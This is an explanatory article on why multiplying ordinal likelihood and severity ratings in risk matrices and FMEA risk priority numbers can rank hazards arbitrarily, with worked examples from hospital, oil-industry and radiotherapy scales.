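# Measurement Flaws in Multiplied Risk Scores and Risk Matrices

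## Risk scores, risk matrices and the kinds of scale they use

A risk score is a single number meant to show how much a danger matters. An assessor rates the danger on a few short scales, most often likelihood and severity scales from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings, usually by multiplying them. A risk matrix is the same idea drawn as a grid, with likelihood categories along one side, severity categories along the other, and a colour or priority level in each cell. Hospitals, oil companies, aviation regulators and governments use these methods to rank dangers. Since the 2000s a number of risk analysts have argued that both methods can rank dangers in the wrong order, but both are still widely used.

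The hospital and ratings in the table below are imaginary, but the scales come from *Model matrix* (2026), a template from the National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA) for organisations in Britain's National Health Service.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Consequence | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose causes lasting disability | 3 (possible) | 4 (major) | 12 | High |
| Patient falls and needs minor treatment | 5 (almost certain) | 2 (minor) | 10 | High |
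| Backup generator fails in a power cut and a patient dies | 2 (unlikely) | 5 (catastrophic) | 10 | High |
| Records system goes down for more than eight hours | 4 (likely) | 2 (minor) | 8 | High |
| Ward fire kills a patient | 1 (rare) | 5 (catastrophic) | 5 | Moderate |
| Visitor makes an informal complaint | 5 (almost certain) | 1 (negligible) | 5 | Moderate |

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, divides the process of producing and using a ranked list of hazards into five phases. The hospital first chooses its factors, here likelihood and consequence. (Some methods add a third, for how easily someone can detect or control the failure.) A ward manager then rates each hazard by choosing the description that fits it best. Third, the hospital combines the ratings, which in NPSA's method means multiplying consequence by likelihood. Fourth, it ranks the results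 and sorts them into grades: 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. The last phase is making decisions, and NPSA's instructions tell organisations to use the scores and colour bands to decide who manages a risk, which risks to treat first and which ones to accept.

In this register, a near-certain informal complaint gets the same score as a rare fatal fire. That tie may be sensible or an accident of the numbering, depending on what the two 5s represent.

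### What a score stands in for

Likelihood is the chance that something happens within a stated period, or the rate at which it happens. Britain's public register of national risks gives the chance over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for malicious acts. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period for malicious acts is shorter because these threats can change much more quickly.

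Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens. Assessors also call it consequence, impact or loss. The harm need not be financial. NPSA rates it in eight domains, so a 5 can be a death, a legal claim above £1 million, or national press coverage bad enough for questions in Parliament. The likelihood rating has to match the chosen harm, so NPSA asks how likely the *consequence* is. An assessor who gives falls a severity of 5 because a fall can kill would have to rate the likelihood of a fatal fall, which is lower than the "almost certain" likelihood of any fall.

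The multiplication is based on expected loss, which is the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and causes a loss of *Lᵢ*, the expected loss is the sum of *pᵢ* × *Lᵢ* over all outcomes. Suppose that in any year a clinic has a 90 per cent chance of no claims, a 9 per cent chance of one £10,000 claim and a 1 per cent chance of one £1 million claim. Its expected loss is £900 plus £10,000, or £10,900 a year.

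With only one possible loss, the sum reduces to probability times loss. This is the definition of risk used with risk matrices, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a *Journal of Petroleum Technology* digest of a 2013 conference paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. An insurer who has never met the clinic's staff can still use the £10,900 figure. The drug error's score of 12 is also a likelihood times a severity, but it has no unit.

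Security analysts split the probability in two and write risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. This is the usual measure of vulnerability in the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lexicon, which the drilling contractors' association IADC reprints in *Vulnerability (degree)*. Consequence is the loss from a successful attack. With a 2 per cent yearly chance of an attempt, a 50 per cent chance of success and $10 million of damage, the product is a valid expected loss of $100,000 a year. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the three parts a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk down, though it described risk as a function of the three, not necessarily their product.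 In practice, analysts often use ratings instead of probabilities and dollar amounts. The DHS definition of a risk score, reprinted in IADC's *Risk Score*, is the result of a "semi-quantitative" method that gauges threat, vulnerability and consequence together. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 would give 24, a number with no unit. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined RAMCAP, a framework of this type that DHS used, and counted the subjectivity and ambiguity of the three numbers among the formula's basic limitations.

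### Stevens's four kinds of scale

The arithmetic that can meaningfully be done with a rating depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The usual classification of scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years disagreeing over whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and Stevens thought the disagreement was really about what "measurement" meant. In the broadest sense, to measure is to assign numerals to things according to a rule. Different rules produce different scales, which can be distinguished by how freely the numerals can be changed while keeping the scale useful.

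| Scale | Example | Changes that leave the scale intact | What the numbers permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any substitution that still gives different things different numbers | Telling same from different, counting cases, finding the commonest class |
| Ordinal | Places in a race, hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | All of the above, plus "greater" and "less", medians and percentiles |
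| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | All of the above, plus comparing differences, means and standard deviations |
| Ratio | Length, weight, money | *x*′ = *ax*, with *a* positive | All of the above, plus multiplying, dividing and "twice as much" |

Ratios of temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit depend on where the scale puts its zero. A day at 20°C looks twice as hot as a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Equal differences stay equal: the steps from 10 to 20°C and from 20 to 30°C are each 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. With lengths, ratios stay the same too, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) gives the general form of Stevens's principle, which is that the only statistics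 to use are those that stay the same under every legitimate renumbering.

Stevens also gives a quick test that suits risk ratings. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values, it is not even an interval scale. Squaring NPSA's consequence ratings turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 into 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The descriptions stay the same, "major" still sits between "moderate" and "catastrophic", and a ward manager could still use the scale. The scale is therefore ordinal, and relabelling it this way can change the order of a list of multiplied scores, which is the main argument against multiplying ratings.

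Stevens was less strict than some of the people who cite him. Although his scheme ruled out taking means of ordinal data, he granted that the practice had a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and he doubted that outlawing it would do any good. He warned that such figures are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have also attacked the scheme itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, and complain that its users ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. That dispute is about how to choose statistical methods. Whichever side is right, the hospital has the narrower problem of justifying, from facts about injuries, the assumption in its calculations that a major injury is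 twice as bad as a minor one.

### Labels, codes and quantities

A 3 on a risk form can be a label, a code or part of a real measurement, and it looks the same in each case.

In NPSA's likelihood table, 3 is a label for "possible", described as "Might happen or recur occasionally", with no frequency or probability given. NPSA wants assessors to predict a frequency or probability where they can, but the table has no cut-offs for turning that prediction into a rating. Krisper calls such numbers placeholders for the names of classes. Few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but multiplication looks reasonable once 3 and 2 replace the words.

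In the national risk register the 3 is a code for a band with stated limits. The UK Government's key runs as follows:

| Likelihood rating | Chance within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

With this key, anyone can turn a rating back into a range of probabilities, which is impossible with "might happen occasionally". But the digits count steps, and each step multiplies the likelihood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition, puts a 3 at about five times the likelihood of a 2, so a 4 is about twenty-five times as likely as a 2. Treating the digits as ordinary numbers would give ratios of only 1.5 and 2. The published grid avoids this error by showing each risk's two ratings side by side without multiplying them. Stating the limits does not solve every problem, because,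 as Krisper reports, Cox proved that such grids cannot rank hazards with full consistency.

Examples of measured quantities are 3 per cent a year and £40,000. The DHS lexicon, in an entry on the page IADC's *Return On Investment (Risk)*, uses "quantitative" only for methods whose numbers keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment. DHS (2010) gives annual lives lost and expected economic impact as examples of units for what it calls absolute risk. An expert's hunch of 3 per cent may be badly wrong, but because it is on a ratio scale, other people can multiply it by a cost, compare it with a hunch of 6 per cent, and eventually check it against a count of what happened.

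A single form can mix all of these kinds of scale. In NPSA's finance row, the bands for legal claims rise tenfold, from £10,000 to £100,000 to £1 million. In the same cells, the bands for loss of budget start at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 per cent, so each step roughly doubles the loss. Going from 3 to 4 therefore means about ten times the money for a claim but about twice the money for a loss of budget. For environmental damage, it means a change in wording from "moderate" to "major". The stated limits can also overlap. More than three days off work is a "minor" injury and four to fourteen days is a "moderate" one, so an employee who misses five days fits both.

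### Why organisations use scores

People use risk scores and matrices mostly because scoring is cheap and quick. Krisper, who wants risk matrices abandoned, acknowledges that they are simple to use, that their traffic-light colours need no explaining, and that people recommend them above all when there is little or no data. An estimate of expected loss needs records of past events or experts willing to commit themselves to probabilities, whereas a risk register needs only a meeting. In the oil industry, Thomas and his co-authors report, the operating company, its contractors and its partners usually fill one in together, most often on a five-by-five grid. Green cells mean "acceptable", yellow cells call for monitoring and for reduction where possible, and red cells require action.

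Much of the appeal of risk scores and matrices is that they put different risks on a common scale. The 2026 national register has 95 entries, from flooding to attacks on satellites, and they fit on one small grid because the scales are not linear. The government leaves slow-moving problems, such as climate change and the effects of AI, off the grid and assesses them by another method. According to the DHS lexicon, relative risk may also give decision-makers what they need without disclosing classified information, and uncertainty may make it more useful than a figure in dollars or lives.

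The UK Ministry of Defence makes a more modest case in *Safety Risk Matrices*, which describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which can wait. Screening requires much less of the numbers than a full ranking does, so a crude scale may be good enough. Advocates in the oil industry go further and say that the visual appeal of matrices improves communication. JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk decisions and found none.

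Official backing has helped too. According to the same digest, standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the American Petroleum Institute (API) and NORSOK, the Norwegian standards organisation, recommend matrices to the oil and gas industry. API uses them to decide which equipment to inspect first. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority scores safety risks from 1 to 25 on the same multiplied grid as NPSA, as its *General aviation policy framework appendix B* shows. The international catalogue of assessment techniques, IEC 31010, describes matrices, risk registers, risk indices and failure mode and effects analysis, the engineering method behind the risk priority number. In the identical Malaysian edition, Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the contents list puts the matrix under techniques for recording and reporting, not under the separate heading for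 techniques that "provide a measure of risk".

The faults that critics find in the ratings, the multiplication and the grid would exist even if every hazard were like a flood, which does not react to defences. People who change their plans in response to a defence, a category that DHS calls "adaptive risk", are a further problem. For this problem, Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response.

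## Why multiplying ordinal ratings gives an arbitrary ranking

The main argument against multiplying ratings has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The ratings carry only order. A likelihood of 3 is higher than a 2, but nobody knows by how much.
2. A conclusion drawn from such ratings has support only if it survives every relabelling, because all numberings that keep the order hold the same information.
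3. The order of multiplied scores does not survive every relabelling.
4. So the ranking partly reflects someone's choice of numbers.

Relabeling an ordinal scale can reverse the ranking of two hazards, even if the order of the categories stays the same. For example, imaginary hazard A has likelihood 2 and severity 5, while hazard B has 3 for both. A's product is 10 and B's is 9, so A ranks higher. If the likelihood categories are relabeled from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, A's product is still 2 × 5 = 10, but B's becomes 4 × 3 = 12. B now ranks higher, although the hazards are the same and B is still one category likelier than A.

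The order changes even under ordinary numberings. The table uses five numberings, each applied to both scales, and all five come from Krisper's list of ways to number the same five labels.

| Numbers, from lowest category to highest | Hazard A | Hazard B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | A |
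| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (low scores are worst) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 0 × 0 = 0 | B |

The last numbering is a legitimate relabelling because it keeps the order of the categories, but multiplying its ratings gives the mildest and worst possible hazards the same score, 4.

The second premise is Stevens's principle about legitimate renumbering, which Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, illustrates with Mohs's scale, a ranking of minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. Suppose one group of minerals has hardness 2, 3 and 4 and another has 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. If we replace each number *x* with 2 to the power *x*, which keeps the order, the averages become 9.3 and 8, so the apparent equality came from the numbering. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, give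 a more consequential example. Boys might score significantly higher than girls on a mathematics test, but the difference might no longer be significant after a researcher squares the scores. If the test measures only order, the original and squared scores are equally legitimate, so the finding would depend on a scaling decision that the researcher probably never stated.

Adding ordinal ratings has the same problem. A and B start with sums of 7 and 6, but changing the likelihood numbers to 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 makes the sums 9 and 12, which reverses the ranking. The consultant Douglas Hubbard, one of the best-known critics of risk matrices, also criticizes scoring methods in general, most fully in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010), written with Dylan Evans. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a summary of Hubbard's critique,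 groups risk matrices with weighted scores, which combine several ordinal scales. Somebody has to choose the weights as well, but they need not be arbitrary. Krisper describes a scheme in which Austria's employment office rated people's risk of future unemployment with weights inferred from historical data, though it drew fierce public criticism for building in society's bias.

### Comparisons that every numbering gets right

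The ranking of two hazards is not arbitrary when one dominates the other, meaning that it rates at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one. The dominant hazard gets the higher product under any order-preserving relabelling that uses positive numbers, because raising either of two positive numbers raises their product.

In all other comparisons, one hazard is likelier and the other more severe. The likelier one ranks first whenever the ratio between the two likelihood numbers exceeds the ratio between the two severity numbers. A relabelling can make either ratio arbitrarily large, so it can put either hazard first.

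A five-by-five grid has 25 cells and 300 pairs of cells. Dominance determines the order of 200 pairs and leaves the other 100 undetermined. But the hazards on a real list are not spread evenly over the grid. The imaginary hospital's register has six hazards, which form 15 pairs, and dominance determines the order of only three. Falls rank above the records failure and the informal complaint, and the generator failure ranks above the ward fire. The drug error has the highest score, 12, but dominates no other hazard. Real registers may well look similar, since few hospitals would leave a common and deadly hazard uncorrected.

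A similar condition applies to averages. One group's average stays above another's under every relabelling only if the share of the first group at or below each level of the scale is never larger than the second group's, and is smaller for at least one level. Larroulet Philippi calls this condition very strong and notes that no weaker condition is enough.

### Adding codes for evenly spaced bands

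Sometimes the assessor knows the spacing between ratings, and multiplying the codes can then be clearly wrong. Suppose each step up either scale represents a tenfold increase. A hazard rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity is a hundred times likelier than one rated 3 for both, but does a hundredth of the damage, so the two have the same expected loss. Multiplying the codes gives them different scores, 5 and 9, while adding the codes correctly gives both a score of 6.

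Logarithms explain why the sums work. Let *p* be the probability and *c* the loss. If each step multiplies the quantity by ten, then, leaving aside the rounding into bands, the two ratings are

likelihood rating = log₁₀ *p* + *a*

severity rating = log₁₀ *c* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend only on where each scale starts. Since log(*pc*) = log *p* + log *c*, the sum of the ratings is log₁₀(*pc*) plus a constant. Equal sums mean equal expected losses, and one extra point means ten times the expected loss. The product of the ratings has no such meaning. One more step of likelihood adds 1 to the product when severity is 1 and 5 when severity is 5, though in both cases the expected loss goes up tenfold.

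Adding the ratings also requires steps of the same size on both scales. Suppose each step up multiplies likelihood by five or severity by ten. A hazard rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity has a sum of 6, while a hazard rated 1 for likelihood and 4 for severity has a sum of 5. But compared with a hazard rated 1 on both scales, the first has 625 times the expected loss and the second has 1,000 times, so the sums rank them in the wrong order. Counting each likelihood step as log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7, of a severity step corrects this. Some designers build the spacing into the grid by using logarithmic axes.

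Car industry engineers already add ratings under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. They rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it, then add the three ratings. A total of up to 6 falls in the lowest class, and totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to integrity levels A to D, with D the most demanding. Krisper objects to adding as much as to multiplying, because arithmetic isn't defined for ordinal scales. That seems too strict, because Krisper also describes all three scales as logarithmic, and adding ratings from logarithmic scales is correct if their steps are even. Krisper's objection to how the bands are defined is harder to answer. An event that happens six times a year falls between the exposure categories "a few times per year" and "once a month or more often". A one-point difference can move a product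 from level D to level C, which by Krisper's account halves the development effort.

Adding the ratings doesn't correct for poorly chosen bands, either. In another of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On four-point scales, the car gets a frequency of 3 and an impact of 2, and the plane gets 1 and 4. The products are 6 and 4, so the car looks worse, though it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper gives the car's total as about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26.) Adding the ratings gives 5 for each, which is better than the wrong order but still hides an almost eightfold difference. This happens partly because the top impact band has no upper limit, and partly because the steps from yearly to monthly to weekly to daily are uneven.

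### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Engineers who recommend risk matrices do not agree on how to number them. For *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched OnePetro, a library of oil and gas papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices". They found 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. From those 407, they kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use, then removed papers that repeated the same example, which left 30. Because these papers all advocate risk matrices, they are a fair guide to what the industry's authors recommend, but not to how often companies follow any particular practice.

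Five of the 30 papers number their scales downward, so that 1 is the worst category, and the rest number upward. The direction can change which of two hazards ranks as worse. For example, suppose two hazards are rated (5, 1) and (2, 3) on five-point scales numbered upward. Their scores are 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks as worse. Numbered downward, the same categories become (1, 5) and (4, 3), with scores of 5 and 12. Low scores are now the bad ones, so the first hazard ranks as worse.

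Reversing a five-point scale replaces each rating *r* with 6 − *r*, so a hazard with ratings *r* and *s* scores

(6 − *r*)(6 − *s*) = 36 − 6(*r* + *s*) + *rs*

The downward score therefore depends on the sum of the upward ratings as well as their product, so the two scores can rank risks differently. Adding the ratings avoids this problem because reversing the scales changes a total of *r* + *s* to 12 − (*r* + *s*). This reverses the numerical order of the totals, so the risks keep the same ranking.

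Multiplying ratings requires scales with a true zero as well as equal steps. Replacing *r* with 6 − *r* keeps the steps equal but still swaps the two hazards' ranks, so proving that the steps were equal would not justify the multiplication. Starting the scales at a different number has the same effect. If both scales run from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, the hazards score 7 × 3 = 21 and 4 × 5 = 20, which also reverses their original order.

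Thomas and colleagues use a published drilling example with six-point scales to show the effect of scale direction. Drilling fluid escapes from a section of a well, and the engineers consider three possible outcomes. The expected losses in the last column are calculated from each outcome's probability and the midpoint of its loss range.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Upward score | Downward score | Expected loss |
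|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million |

The usual upward numbering ranks the outcomes in exactly the reverse order of expected loss. The gap between the first two is too small to matter, but the blowout ranks last even though its expected loss, $2.5 million, is twice that of either. That figure depends on where the top band ends. The band has no upper limit, so the paper assumes one of $80 million, which gives a midpoint of $50 million. A higher limit would raise the blowout's expected loss and make the ranking even worse.

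They next moved the boundaries between categories. They kept the lowest band on each scale (probabilities up to 1 per cent, losses up to $100,000) and made each later boundary *n* times the one before. With *n* = 2 the probability boundaries are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent, and with *n* = 3 they are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 per cent. They varied one scale at a time and compared the rankings of the three drilling outcomes. On the upward probability scale, the well-control problem ranks first when *n* is 2.15, last when it is 2.20 and second when it is 2.25. Between 2.15 and 2.20 its score drops from 25 to 20 because a boundary rises past its probability of 10 per cent, yet nobody could give a technical reason for preferring one value of *n* to the other.

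In one of the four set-ups, with upward numbering and a varying loss scale, the ranking stayed at severe fluid loss, then well control, then blowout. This is the reverse of their order by expected loss, so a stable ranking can still be wrong. The test also differs from the relabelling criticism because it applies even to bands with exact numerical limits.

The review's third measure is the "lie factor", adapted from Edward Tufte's work on misleading charts. It is the proportional change in the real quantity between two categories, divided by the proportional change in the rating. In the drilling matrix, the middle of loss category 3 is $625,000 and the middle of category 4 is $3 million, a rise of 380 per cent. The rating rises from 3 to 4, or 33.3 per cent, so the lie factor is 380 divided by 33.3, or 11.4. A table in the full paper lists lie factors for nine papers. Averaged over each scale,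 they range from 1 to 745 for consequence and from 3 to 5,935 for probability. The table contradicts the full paper's text, which says that none of the 30 papers gave enough information to calculate a lie factor, a claim JPT repeats.

The lie factor is the weakest part of the review. It assumes that a rating should be proportional to the quantity it represents, which is a fair requirement if people multiply the ratings as though they were amounts. But a scale on which each category represents ten times the one before also does badly, with a lie factor of 9 between categories 1 and 2 and 36 between categories 4 and 5. Such a scale is fine as long as people add the codes. The review accepts logarithmic plots as a legitimate exception to Tufte's principle. It objects that matrices distort by different amounts in different parts of the same grid, and the band widths are better evidence of that.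 Among the papers with numerical bands, likelihood category 3 covers between 0.9 and 18 per cent of the total range.

### Football numbers and raffle tickets

Since the 1950s, some people have disputed the premise that a conclusion must survive every relabelling. The most famous objection is a story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine, and the first-year team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. The professor consults a statistician, who finds that the team's numbers average 50.3, while all the numbers put into the machine average 54.3 with a standard deviation of 16. The professor objects that shirt numbers are only names and can't be added. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The gap of 4 is a quarter of a standard deviation,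 and multiplying by the square root of 1,600 gives a test value of 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a random draw would produce so large a value less than once in a hundred times, so someone has probably tampered with the machine.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that Lord's story about football numbers obeys Stevens's rules, even though the statistician reaches a sensible conclusion by averaging numbers that serve only to tell players apart. His question was about the machine that dispensed the numbers, and they say he used the average to measure how biased it was. They argue that this bias belongs on an interval scale, for which Stevens allows averaging.

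Lord's story gives little support to risk scores, whoever is right about Stevens. A hospital could use Lord's method to test whether one ward gives higher ratings than another, because that question is only about the ratings. But where the numbers came from matters a good deal when the hospital wants to know whether a drug error is a bigger danger than a fall, because that question is about the events themselves.

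Velleman and Wilkinson object more broadly that data do not have a fixed scale type. Their example is a raffle at a statisticians' reception, where guests were given tickets numbered from 1 as they arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared 126 with her own number to see if she had won, which treats it as a name. She then looked round and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people there, which treats it as a count. Either Velleman or Wilkinson, holding ticket 56, realised that he had come too early to win, which treats it as a position in an order. How a number can be used depends on the question and on what else people know, in this case that the tickets were handed out in sequence.

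They also quote the statistician John Tukey on measurements that fall just short of an interval scale because of small calibration errors. Treating such data as merely ordinal would discard most of the information in them. They also point out that researchers have often got useful results from statistics that Stevens's scheme rules out. Other critics of Stevens used simulations to argue that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales hardly matters for typical data.

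These arguments apply poorly to risk registers, though they are good points about statistics. The simulations concern tests on whole samples, where the effects of a few uneven steps may average out, whereas a register compares single hazards. The argument from experience lacks support here, because Thomas and his co-authors found no published study in which matrices had improved decisions. Velleman and Wilkinson also say that once an analyst has reached a conclusion, it is right to ask whether the data could plausibly have the kind of scale that the conclusion requires. Ranking by products requires a likelihood rated 4 to be twice a likelihood rated 2. In the British national risk register it is about twenty-five times as large, so multiplying those ratings would fail the test that Stevens's critics propose.

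### What partial knowledge of the spacing can settle

The premise easiest to dispute is that ratings carry only order. Larroulet Philippi points out that, strictly speaking, a scale is ordinal only if nothing is known about its spacing. A scale with unequal steps need not be ordinal, though researchers tend to assume it is. Someone might know that the steps are unequal but that no step is three or more times as large as another. That knowledge would rule out many relabellings, and more conclusions would hold under all the remaining ones.

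Larroulet Philippi models a researcher's beliefs about a number *K*, which measures how far an average on the scale can be trusted. *K* is 1 if the steps are equal and close to 0 if they are so uneven that a higher computed average is no evidence of a higher real one. If a single probability distribution describes the researcher's beliefs, the ban on averages makes sense only if the researcher is certain that *K* is near 0. But that requires knowing a great deal about the spacing, while "ordinal" should mean that the spacing is unknown. Someone with evenly spread beliefs about *K* would have to accept the average as some evidence. Complete ignorance, modelled as a whole set of probability distributions, can also support the ban, but Larroulet Philippi doubts that real researchers are ever so ignorant. Even the spacing of Mohs's scale, the textbook ordinal scale, isn't completely unknown.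 Mohs thought that its steps, apart from the last, were not wildly different, and measurements published in 1954 largely confirmed this.

This seems right, and it applies to risk ratings too. A ward manager who rates one injury "major" and another "minor" has some idea how much worse the major one is. The relabelling argument is therefore too strict if it allows every renumbering that keeps the order. But Larroulet Philippi's case concerns averages, for which equal steps are enough. Products need more, as the numbering from 3 to 7 showed, so the useful knowledge here is how many times likelier and how many times worse one risk is than another.

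An assessor who can set limits on those ratios can settle many of the comparisons that dominance leaves open. Suppose the assessor is confident that each likelihood step multiplies the chance by between two and four, and that each severity step multiplies the harm by between five and ten. Suppose too that all hazards in a category are alike. Hazard A from the opening example, rated (2, 5), is two severity steps above hazard B, rated (3, 3), and one likelihood step below it. A's harm is therefore at least 25 times B's and its chance at least a quarter of B's, so its expected loss is more than six times B's for any values within those limits. The limits are too wide to settle (5, 1) against (2, 3), because three likelihood steps could multiply the chance by anything from 8 to 64, and two severity steps could multiply the harm by anything from 25 to 100.

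Under these assumptions, 69 of the 100 open pairs on a five-by-five grid have a definite answer. The ordinary product of 1-to-5 ratings ranks 46 of those pairs correctly, ties 11 and reverses 12. An assessor who can state these assumptions has a reason to stop using the product, because they can compare the hazards directly and mark the remaining 31 pairs as undecided.

### Numbers chosen on purpose

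A defender of scoring could accept the whole argument but deny that the numbers are arbitrary, because somebody chose them for a reason. Hillson (2019), in *Scoring Schemes for Prioritising Project Risks*, makes roughly this case for a scheme that several leading project management standards suggest. The scheme rates probability as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and impact as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8. A small group of consultants arrived at these numbers by trial and error in the mid-1990s. Hillson is clear that they are not measurements, so a probability score of 0.1 does not mean a 10 per cent chance, and nobody can convert the product into days or dollars.

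The consultants doubled the impact numbers at each step because they thought impact should count for more than probability, so that a tiny chance of disaster would outrank a near-certain minor problem. With their numbers, the fatal ward fire would score 0.08 and the informal complaint 0.045, although the two tie at 5 in the imaginary hospital's register. The scheme also avoids all ties, which are a familiar problem with ordinary products such as the risk priority number in engineering.

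This defence is better than most because the numbers express a judgement that people can discuss, but the judgement is too loose to determine the numbers. Hillson says the impact score could equally have tripled or increased tenfold at each step. With doubling, a high-probability, medium-impact risk scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and ranks above a low-probability, high-impact one at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. With tripling, the low-probability risk ranks higher. Both versions give impact more weight than probability, and Hillson prefers doubling because it was workable, simple to understand and practical to implement. A company can adopt either as its policy on how heavily to count severe outcomes, but the resulting order isn't evidence of which risk is larger.

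## Gaps and ties in multiplied scores: engineering failures and software flaws

Engineers multiply ratings in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method of looking for weak points in a design or process before they cause harm. A team lists the ways each part or step could fail, with their causes and effects, and rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effects would be), occurrence (how often the failure happens), and detection (how hard it is to catch in time). A detection rating of 10 means the failure will probably go unnoticed. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) and usually deals with the highest RPNs first.

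RPNs run from 1 to 1,000, but the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, which leaves 88 per cent of the range empty, as Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) point out in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*. No RPN can be a multiple of 11, 13 or any larger prime, because none of the ratings is. The next value below 1,000 is 900, followed by 810 and 800. Lower down, many combinations share a value. The products 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 combinations. For 120, the ratings are 2, 6 and 10; 3, 4 and 10; 3, 5 and 8; or 4, 5 and 6, each in any of six orders.

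A failure with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 scores 120, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scales that TG-100, a task group of American medical physicists, drew up for radiotherapy. On these scales, severity 10 is a catastrophe and severity 2 is an inconvenience. Detection 2 is a 0.2 per cent chance that the failure goes unnoticed, and detection 10 is a chance above 20 per cent. Both failures happen equally often, so the inconvenience goes unnoticed between 100 and 500 times as often as the catastrophe. The equal scores would be right if a catastrophe were 100 to 500 times as bad as an inconvenience, but most patients would consider it worse than that.

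A one-step change in a rating can move the RPN by anything from 1 to 100 points. Raising severity from *S* to *S* + 1 adds

(*S* + 1) × *O* × *D* − *S* × *O* × *D* = *O* × *D*

so the size of the jump depends entirely on the other two ratings. If occurrence and detection are both 8, as in an example from Ciani and colleagues, one step of severity adds 64 points. If both are 1, it adds a single point. Two engineers who differ by one step on severity may therefore barely change one failure's score but move another past a dozen rivals.

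### Which of these faults matter

Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" and criticizes it for treating ordinal ratings as quantities, having gaps in its scale, giving very different failures the same number, and varying in its sensitivity to small changes.

The last of these is a weak criticism on its own, because real quantities behave the same way. An extra 1 per cent chance of failure costs more when the failure is expensive, and a good score should reflect that. The RPN's flaw is that a one-point step in a rating has no fixed size. On the TG-100 scales, moving occurrence from 4 to 5 doubles the frequency, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, but raises the RPN by only a quarter. Gaps can mislead a manager who reads the RPN as a mark out of 1,000, but they do no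 harm if a team uses RPNs only to rank failures.

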